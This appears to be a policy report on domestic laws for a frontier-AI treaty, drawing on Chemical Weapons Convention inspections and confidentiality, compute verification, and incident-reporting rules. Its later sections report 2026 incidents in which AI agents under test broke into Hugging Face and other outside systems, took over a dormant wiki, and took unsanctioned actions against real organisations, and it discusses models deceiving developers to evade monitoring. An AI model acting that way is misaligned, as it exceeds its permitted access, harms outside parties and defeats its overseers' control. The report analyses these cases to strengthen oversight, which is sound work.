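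For example, suppose that ten developers each submit six models a year, and that each review occupies 12 technical staff for 20 working days. The 60 reviews would take 14,400 person-days. If each person works 220 days a year, the regulator would need about 65 evaluators, plus lawyers, inspectors and managers. That is nearly twice the size of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, though the comparison is rough because that unit has a different job. A calculation like this would at least give other parties something specific to question.

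Pay determines whether the regulator can fill its technical posts. The law should let it pay more than ordinary civil-service rates, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, though matching the industry's top salaries would be unrealistic. The law should also set a waiting period before officials can join a company they have reviewed, but too long a wait could deter good candidates. A treaty could ask each party to report how the regulator's salaries compare with those at developers for similar work, how many technical posts have been empty for over six months and how many evaluators leave each year.

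The regulator also needs its own access to computing power. If each of the 60 reviews a year lasts a month, about five will be under way at any time. At 500 chips per review, the regulator would need around 2,500 chips. These numbers are illustrative. A party could report the chip-hours available to its regulator and whether its evaluators can run a model on machines the developer does not control. Renting chips may not make the regulator independent, because several large compute operators also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do.

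The source of a regulator's budget affects its independence as much as the budget's size. If the ministry that promotes AI can cut the regulator's funding every year, being a separate office gives the regulator little protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it can spend. An AI regulator could be funded in a similar way, with fees fixed by law so that developers could not bargain over them or threaten to withhold them. Setting the budget for several years at a time would also help.

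Not every party would need a regulator of this size. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to act directly in an emergency. It also recommends making Britain's institute an arm's-length body, one that operates at some distance from ministers. A country with no frontier developers could accept another party's evaluations and keep a small team to read them, question them and order a model withdrawn from its market. A country that hosts the developers would need to show that it could evaluate models itself.

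## Declarations, inspections and trade secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

An AI regulator would need to know what companies were doing with their chips and be able to check what they reported. Chemical companies have faced both requirements since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used to make inks, plastics and medicines, so its 193 parties have to monitor private industry too. AI chips pose a similar problem, because a data centre that forecasts the weather could also train a frontier model.

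### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its obligations. A party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its nationals abroad, to do anything the convention forbids to states. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and the other parties, and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. Under Article VI, which contains the main industrial duties, each party must make yearly declarations about certain chemicals and plants and give inspectors access. A government can do this only if its own law requires companies to report the data and admit the inspectors.

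Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine most of what companies report. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin, and other chemicals with almost no use outside weapons. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and dyes but also mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Large producers of other organic chemicals also report, because they might be able to convert their equipment to make weapons.

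The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets much higher thresholds for Schedule 3 and other chemicals (Federation of American Scientists copy) than for Schedule 2 chemicals (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site copy).

| Chemicals | Companies declare a site above | Routine inspections possible above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
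| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Schedule 1 chemicals have a separate, stricter regime. In the United States, a declared site that makes more than 100 grams of them is open to inspection, according to Chan Robles' copy of the federal regulation, *15 C.F.R. Part 716*.

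Under Schedule 2, the threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for a declaration. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring a short declaration for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and reserving routine inspections for runs above 10²⁵. Smaller developers would face little paperwork, and the national authority would already know a company by the time it reached the frontier.

Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output in bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An AI developer could report its training compute the same way, to reveal less about its methods to rivals. But each legal threshold would have to fall on a boundary between bands, or the report wouldn't always show whether a training run had crossed it.

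Companies report to the OPCW through their national authorities. In Britain, they enter their figures in the authority's secure online database, and the authority forwards them through the OPCW's secure exchange system, according to the *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. For Schedule 2 sites, figures for the past year are due within 90 days after the year ends, and plans for the next year are due at least 60 days before it begins. If a company later adds an activity to those plans, its government must declare it at least five days before it starts. AI developers change their plans often, so a yearly forecast with short notice of extra runs might suit them better than a full application for each run.

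Some states miss these deadlines. Three of the 24 parties with 2026 plans to declare for Schedule 1 facilities were late, according to OPCW (2026). This was a fairly poor record for the most dangerous chemicals.

### How many parties have the laws

As of 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had laws covering all the "initial measures", according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). These measures are definitions, controls on chemicals and their trade, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a power to make regulations and a national authority. Another 36 parties had laws covering some of them. The remaining 27 had passed no law or had not told the OPCW about one.

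Even the figure of 130 somewhat overstates the parties' progress, because the initial measures are the minimum for a country with no declarable chemical industry. Only 118 parties had complete provisions on inspectors' access to facilities, and 127 on protecting confidential information. Many of the others may have no plant to inspect, but the OPCW notes that some parties with declarable plants had yet to report the extra laws they need. The figures are also self-reported by governments, several of which told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their own legislation.

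In 2025, every party except Somalia had a national authority. A government can often appoint an office by decree, but it usually needs parliament to give that office powers over companies.

In 2003, about a third of the parties reported legislation covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). That year the parties agreed an action plan with a target of November 2005 for the missing laws. The share of parties with such legislation reached 57% in 2013 and 67% in 2025, two decades after the target date. The comparison with 2003 is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. The plan was also not the only pressure on governments, since a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliged every state to legislate against terrorists' use of such weapons. Still, the plan brought deadlines and legal help, and the yearly counts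 that followed show which governments are behind.

Keeping the laws up to date has been harder than passing them. In 2019 the parties added new nerve agents to Schedule 1, including the Novichok type used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 parties had amended their law or had a law that needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on amendments, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW.

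The OPCW found that some national laws refer directly to the convention's list of chemicals, while others copy the chemicals into a statute, a regulation or a control list. A copy goes out of date unless somebody amends it when the list changes. For chemicals the damage is limited, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it. An AI treaty that keeps its compute threshold in an annex would face the same problem without a general ban to limit the damage, which strengthens the case for national statutes that refer to the annex's current number.

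### A routine inspection

Suppose the OPCW chooses to inspect a plant that makes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The government receives notice, including the inspectors' names, at least 48 hours before they reach the site. It must acknowledge the notice within an hour and can no longer remove anyone from the team. Under the general rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government may object to an approved inspector at any time before such a notice, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days.

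Once the inspectors enter the country, the government has to help them reach the plant within 12 hours. Plant managers then brief them for no more than three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts and escorts the inspectors.

Inspectors spend much of the visit checking records. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, they use purchase, production, consumption and sales records to work out a material balance. If the plant started the year with 3 tonnes of a chemical, made 20 and sold 18, there should be 5 tonnes in storage. Inspectors also look at feed lines, the outside of reaction vessels and waste equipment, but may not operate anything themselves. They can question staff in the presence of a government representative, who may object to a question as irrelevant.

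The plant's staff normally take any samples while the inspectors watch. The inspectors test them on site where possible, mainly to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If a sample needs further analysis, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories test it separately. The government may keep part of every sample.

The visit ends within 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Within a day of the visit's end, the team reviews its written preliminary findings with the government and the plant. The final report follows within ten days. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and it stays confidential. The American regulation gives a company at least seven working days to comment on the report, according to govinfo (2021). If doubts remain, the OPCW's Director-General asks the government to explain, and then takes the matter to the Executive Council.

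An AI inspector could work out a similar balance for compute. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. If the operator declares work totalling 2 × 10²⁵, roughly a week of the site's full capacity is unaccounted for. Idle or faulty chips might explain the gap, so the inspector would compare the operator's logs with its electricity use and with customers' own reports. A law would have to require the operator to keep those logs, which it might otherwise delete within days.

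Physical evidence would help an AI inspector much less than it helps a chemical weapons inspector. Traces of a chemical can stay in pipes and waste for a long time, but an operator can stop a training run and wipe the disks in minutes. Two days' notice would be too long for a visit meant to catch a hidden run, unless the site already sent its logs to a recorder that the operator could not alter.

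### Managed access

A company that lets inspectors in may have secrets unrelated to the treaty, and the convention uses managed access to protect them. Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which one party requests because it suspects another of cheating, though no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present or absent. In a large complex, inspectors may have to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all.

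If the host blocks inspectors' access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.

Random selection would work well in a data centre with hundreds of identical racks. Logging off the computers would not work, because the inspector would be there to examine them. The rule on chemical analysis is more promising, because an inspector's software could compare a run with the developer's declaration and report only whether the two matched, without displaying the code. Both sides would need to examine that software before the visit so that they could trust it, as governments may already do with the OPCW's equipment.

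### The American exceptions

The convention's rules look much the same across countries unless a national law changes them. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (BIS, 1998) gives the OPCW access to American plants but adds three limits.

Under section 307, the president may refuse a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This power covers both routine and challenge inspections. Section 304 forbids sending samples from American sites to a laboratory abroad.

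The third limit is that officials need the owner's consent or a warrant to inspect a site. They must first ask for consent, which the owner may refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show that the convention covers the site and that the OPCW chose it by the proper method, but they need no evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, so a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

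Critics in the arms-control community object most to the president's power to refuse inspections. The convention lets a state protect secrets during an inspection, but no clause lets it refuse a routine one. A country with something to hide could pass the same law and cite the American example. Critics also argue that other governments will trust a finding of innocence less if only laboratories in the inspected country have handled the samples.

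Defenders of the US limits on inspections reply that the Senate approved the convention in 1997 only with conditions, including the ban on exporting samples, so the realistic alternative was not to join. A sample can reveal a valuable industrial process, and some OPCW-approved laboratories in the United States can test it. Warrants protect companies' constitutional right against unreasonable searches. No president is publicly known to have used the power to refuse an inspection.

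The warrant rules are the easiest of these to defend. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches in challenge inspections, and an administrative warrant requires only facts that the government should already have. The sample ban is less clear-cut, because the convention requires the state's agreement before samples are taken off-site for analysis from Schedule 3 plants, but not from Schedule 2 plants. The refusal power is much harder to reconcile with the text. It has apparently never been used, which is somewhat reassuring, but other states can hardly rely on it staying unused in a crisis.

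A similar power could make a frontier AI treaty ineffective. American armed forces and intelligence agencies use commercial models, so a president could plausibly claim that almost any large data centre affects national security. China could do the same. The treaty would need to say that a state which refuses an inspection must offer other evidence within a fixed number of days, and that the case stays open until the treaty organisation accepts that evidence. Implementing laws should also provide a fast procedure for warrants, because 48 hours leaves little time to get one from a judge.

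A criminal warrant may also be hard to get if a foreign government's suspicion of a secret training run is based on intelligence that it won't show to an American judge. An implementing law could let officials present this intelligence in a closed hearing, but they would still need the foreign government's permission to use it.

### Keeping companies' secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could harm that state or the convention.

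A policy that the parties adopted in 1997 (OPCW) classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. The state that supplies the information has the final say on its level, according to guidance from OPCW (2008). Officials may see the information only if they need it for their work. Documents that inspectors need at only one plant can stay locked up there.

The OPCW routinely gives parties each other's declarations, since they would otherwise have to take the OPCW's word that everyone complies. For AI, declarations might include the addresses of the largest data centres, which spies and saboteurs could use. The treaty organisation could instead give parties only the totals for each country and keep exact locations and serial numbers in its chip register.

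OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their general duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. Inspectors may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance. If someone leaks, the Director-General must investigate and punish the person responsible, and in a serious case can lift their immunity so a court can try them.

The convention offers little to a company whose secret leaks, because its confidentiality annex rules out any OPCW liability for leaks by its staff. American law partly fills this gap. Section 103 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets people sue the United States government for wrongs that international inspectors commit on American soil, and the government cannot plead immunity. An AI treaty should require every party to offer something similar, because a stolen frontier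 model could be worth billions of dollars, more than any inspector could repay.

### What an AI authority would need to hold

Secrets are safest if they are never collected, so the table applies the convention's principle of minimum information to the main things that officials in an AI regime might want to see.

| Information | What the authority should receive | What can stay with the company |
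|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Number, type, location, owner and serial numbers | Detailed network and security plans |
| Training compute | Total for each run and a summary of the logs | The full logs, sealed against changes |
| Training code | Confirmation that it matches the declaration, and a digital fingerprint | The code itself |
| Training data | Main sources, size, any dangerous content and a fingerprint | The dataset |
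| Evaluation results | Methods, scores and serious failures | Answers that would help someone build a weapon |
| Model weights | A fingerprint of the version that evaluators tested | Every copy of the weights |

A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the string changes. An inspector can therefore check that a developer has presented the same model or dataset it declared, without keeping a copy.

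An authority never needs to keep a copy of model weights, the full training code, the full dataset or users' conversations. Weights, the numbers set during training, are the most dangerous of these to collect. Someone who steals them has the finished model and needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a chemical sample still has to build a factory. If ten parties' authorities each kept a copy, spies would have ten more places to steal the weights from.

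This seems to conflict with independent testing, because evaluators may need to run a model on a machine the developer does not control. They could bring a sealed machine to the developer's building, load the weights there, run the tests and erase its storage before they leave. If they suspected the developer would destroy evidence, the law could let them order it to keep on site a sealed copy that neither side could open alone.

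Like the convention, MIRI's draft treaty would limit what information leaves a site. Inspectors would get supervised access to code and data on site, and could not remove the data. But they would see far more than the convention's inspectors do, since developers would have to disclose all the code and data for any training run that needed approval. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A ban on removing files also wouldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they read. An American engineer who read a Chinese developer's code could go home with a one-sentence idea that makes training much cheaper.

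The EU's AI Act relies more on rules for how officials handle information after they get it. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect trade secrets and source code, secure their systems, and delete the data once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a country outside the EU only under an arrangement that protects it adequately. These rules are workable for chip inventories and evaluation reports, which an authority has to study for weeks and compare with other companies' records. For code, datasets and weights, MIRI's rule is safer, because deleting a file does not help if someone has already copied it.

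A developer might label an alarming test result a trade secret, and its government might then give the result the highest classification to avoid embarrassment. The national law should therefore not let anyone use secrecy to withhold evidence of a breach or a serious danger, at least from the treaty organisation's inspectors.

### What hardware could check

Technical checks could spare inspectors from seeing much of this information. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such checks on a scale from ready to use to speculative, and found that those treaties need most are the least developed. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to verify them.

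Cloud providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long, without revealing the customer's code. But they don't cover companies that own their chips, and each provider's records are incomplete if a customer splits its work between several providers.

Software can also be used to estimate what chips are doing from their power use, memory and network traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against deliberate disguise. Reinforcement learning may be particularly hard to recognise, because the model generates large amounts of text during training, which can look much like serving customers.

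Power meters can show that a large site is busy, but other work, such as climate simulation, also uses a lot of electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other work as AI training. An authority could inspect a site because of a high reading, but it would be unwise to fine a company on that basis.

The most useful device for a treaty would be a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counted its operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and software can access them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, less than 1% of an H100's transistors in total, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meters. Counting from April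 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the process would finish in late 2031 at the earliest.

Ansari thinks such devices need only show that someone has tampered with them, like the seals the IAEA uses at nuclear sites, because no chip could resist a determined government forever. People would still have to go and check the seals. A treaty agreed in the next few years would have to start with billing records, power meters and inspectors. Its implementing laws should let the authority require meters in new chips once such meters work, since chipmakers will have little reason to add them unless required.

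## Reporting the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

An authority could use meters and inspectors to measure how much computing a company does, but it would depend mainly on the developer's own report to learn that a model had just broken into another company's systems. The existing reporting laws had their first real trial in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) reached real systems while companies and a government institute were testing them.

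### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype not meant for public release, and that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would tell the owners of those services directly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the European Commission's AI Office.

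OpenAI could have raised the alarm much earlier. In a technical report published on 26 August, it said that it had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It told the three organisations and its outside testing partner on 27 July, and the public on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, so at least 12 weeks had passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected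 anything.

According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents it was testing between 25 and 28 July took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm. Before publishing its account, it notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place.

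Two more OpenAI cases emerged later in the year. In the first, the company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and filled it with about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report in the second case, known as RubyGems.

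### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that such requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), one question is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

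*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

An investigation would have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because of this exclusion and because Article 55 places that duty on developers whose models are on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell its prototype.

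The Commission has some arguments on its side. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, not just its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face breach, and if it was already on the EU market, the duties applied to it regardless of the prototype's status. Bastians and Herbosch think this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

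The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly fits an accidental break-in by an agent on the internet. Overall, the Commission seems to have a reasonable case where a released model took part, and a weak one where the only model involved was a prototype.

The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise to report serious incidents over a model's entire life cycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed, but the code is voluntary, and the Commission could hardly fine a company for breaking a promise that went beyond the Act.

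### One event under six sets of rules

A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough for the law to require a report. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three US state laws have since added their own requirements. China's entry in the table comes from its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and apply to network operators in general.

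| Rules | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Events before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Covered for companies that sign |
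| California | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, police or another safety agency | Covered, if one of the four triggers applies |
| New York | Same definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| Illinois | Same definition | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Same as California |
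| China | Harm to networks or data above a set grade, for example direct losses over 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | No special rule for AI models |

The three American states share one definition of a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the definition's four triggers require actual harm, starting at bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet the first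 two of these conditions but doubt that it meets the third, and they conclude that it was arguably not reportable.

The American and European rules therefore have different gaps. California's law covers unreleased models but usually won't require a developer to report a break-in that injures nobody. Serious cyberattacks are reportable under the EU code, though the Act behind it may not cover unreleased models. If a model already on sale in Europe broke into a company's database and hurt nobody, a developer that had signed the code would have five days to report a serious breach to the AI Office, but it probably wouldn't have to report the breach to California.

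California would require a report within 15 days if a model in training deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe, even if this affected nobody outside the company. The EU probably would not require one, because the Act's definition depends on harm that has already happened. The Next Web describes a similar gap in the case of the German wiki, where nobody has shown measurable harm and no deadline clearly applies.

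China's measures require whoever runs the damaged network to report the incident. If an agent from an American test cost a firm in Shanghai 6 million yuan, the firm would have four hours to report but might not know that an AI model was responsible. The developer might know exactly what had happened but would have no clear duty to tell China, so neither government would have a full account of the incident.

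AISI's test reveals a different gap, because AISI neither develops nor sells models and so has none of the duties that apply to developers. Anthropic's duty to report in California would begin only when Anthropic discovered the incident, which might depend on AISI telling it. The three cases Anthropic found also happened in environments that another company had built.

A proposed American law would widen the gap around testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. Yet *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, which may explain the mismatch.

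### What the laws would have to share

A treaty's definition of a reportable incident should cover any event in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems or defeats the controls meant to contain it, even if nobody is harmed. It should also cover harm to people, property or critical infrastructure. The duty to report should apply before release and during tests, and to evaluators as well as developers. The first part of this definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three cases and probably the wiki. AISI's case is harder to cover because the agents had permission to use the internet, so the definition should also include deliberate attempts by a model to deceive or attack outsiders.

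Such a broad definition would cover some trivial events. An agent that opens a forbidden file on the company's own test machine has technically defeated a control. The parties could ask for a yearly count of these events, and for individual reports only when an agent reached an outside system or came close. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar approach, with wide coverage where the reporting burden is light and narrow coverage where it is heavy. They would also let regulators adjust the scope as people learn which events matter.

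Reporting deadlines differ between jurisdictions even for the same event. A developer that discovered a serious cybersecurity breach at noon on 1 July would have until 4 July to report it in New York and Illinois, 6 July under the EU code and 16 July in California, assuming that each rule covered the event. The treaty should require a report within 72 hours and let parties demand one sooner, with a limit of 24 hours where an attack is still under way or lives are at risk. Anthropic's conduct in July suggests that 72 hours is feasible. It identified all three of its cases within about a day of starting the review and told the affected organisations three days after that.

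The treaty also has to specify when the reporting period starts. OpenAI saw the first signs in late May but traced the Hugging Face breach to its models only in July. If the period started when a company had reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and a containment failure counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report by early June. The authority that received that report might have told OpenAI to stop the evaluation. If the period started only once a company was certain, companies would have a reason to investigate slowly.

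Reports under the state laws contain too little for another country to act on. In California, the developer must give the date and nature of the incident but not who was affected, according to the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A first notice under the treaty should include the model's identity, the known dates, whether the event is continuing, and the organisations and countries affected. Later reports would add the chain of events, the causes and the corrective measures. The EU code is a good basis for these reports, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists all of these details among the code's required contents.

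Some international work on a common form already exists. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria. It also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and the Commission wants its reporting rules to align with that monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The G7 countries' voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, agreed in 2023, encourages companies to share information about incidents. Companies can report publicly on how they follow the code by answering an OECD questionnaire, but their answers describe general practice rather than particular incidents.

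The OECD's framework could supply the headings for a treaty's reporting form, though it was designed for all kinds of AI incidents and has no deadlines or legal force. The OECD's monitor can't replace reports to governments. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers events that began in April, but nobody outside the company could have known about them before late July.

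National laws also need a deadline for passing reports on to other countries. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires the state where an accident happens to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected. For AI, the authority that received the first report could have 24 hours to pass it to the treaty body and to every country with an affected organisation. Since the developer would have 72 hours to make the first report, those countries' governments would know within four days. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a comparable exchange between national AI safety institutes, including China's, within 24 to 48 hours.

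Current laws hinder the exchange of incident reports between governments. California law lets the state share reports with its own officials and the federal government but doesn't expressly allow it to send them abroad. Before the EU can share reports, it needs a confidentiality arrangement with the receiving country. Laws implementing the treaty would need to authorise the exchange in advance, because officials can't negotiate a secrecy agreement in 24 hours. They should also require developers to warn victims directly, as Anthropic did, without waiting for governments to do so.

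Much of the rest can differ from country to country. New York can use its financial regulator and Illinois its emergency agency, as long as someone there is available to take calls and knows whom to contact abroad. Parties can add triggers for reporting, decide whether the victim must report as well, and choose how much to tell the public. California plans to give its governor and legislature a yearly anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Another country might publish each case once the developer has fixed the weakness.

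### Unreliable reports and the fear of liability

Companies can reasonably object that after three days they may not know what happened. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary, and within a week it had to add the four other services to them. A mistaken early report could lead a government to blame the wrong company, or even the wrong country.

Staged reporting deals with most of this. Under the EU code, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission accepts incomplete first reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a simple notice should be enough at first if a full report would distract engineers from stopping the damage. On the treaty form, the developer should mark which statements it has confirmed and which it only suspects, and national laws should not punish an honest mistake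 that the developer corrects promptly. A government may still overreact to a suspicion marked as such, but it would have more reason to overreact if it first learned of the attack from the victim.

The fear of liability is better founded. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but a report can still lead to an investigation and a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents and now face possible EU proceedings. A rival that never searched its records has no incidents to explain, so a company's lawyers might well conclude that it is safer not to search.

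One common reply is to limit how courts can use the reports. A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting incident reports as evidence, but it does not protect records that the company would have kept anyway. A treaty could require the same rule for first notices. An injured company could still prove its case from the developer's logs, and a regulator could still punish the poor security that allowed the incident. Broader immunity would go too far, because a developer could escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it.

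Protecting reports does little for incidents that nobody discovers. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to read through old test runs, and outsiders found the German wiki. National laws should require developers and evaluators to monitor tests of dangerous abilities while they run, and to keep the logs for at least a year. The penalty for failing to look for incidents should be heavier than that for an incident the company finds and reports on time. Laws should also let outsiders report incidents, as California's law does.

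## Protecting employees after the OpenAI dismissals

If a company hides an incident from the authorities, its employees are the people most likely to know about it, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. Many countries therefore forbid retaliation against whistleblowers. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how much these laws would protect people who work on AI safety.

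### What happened at OpenAI

Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

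According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

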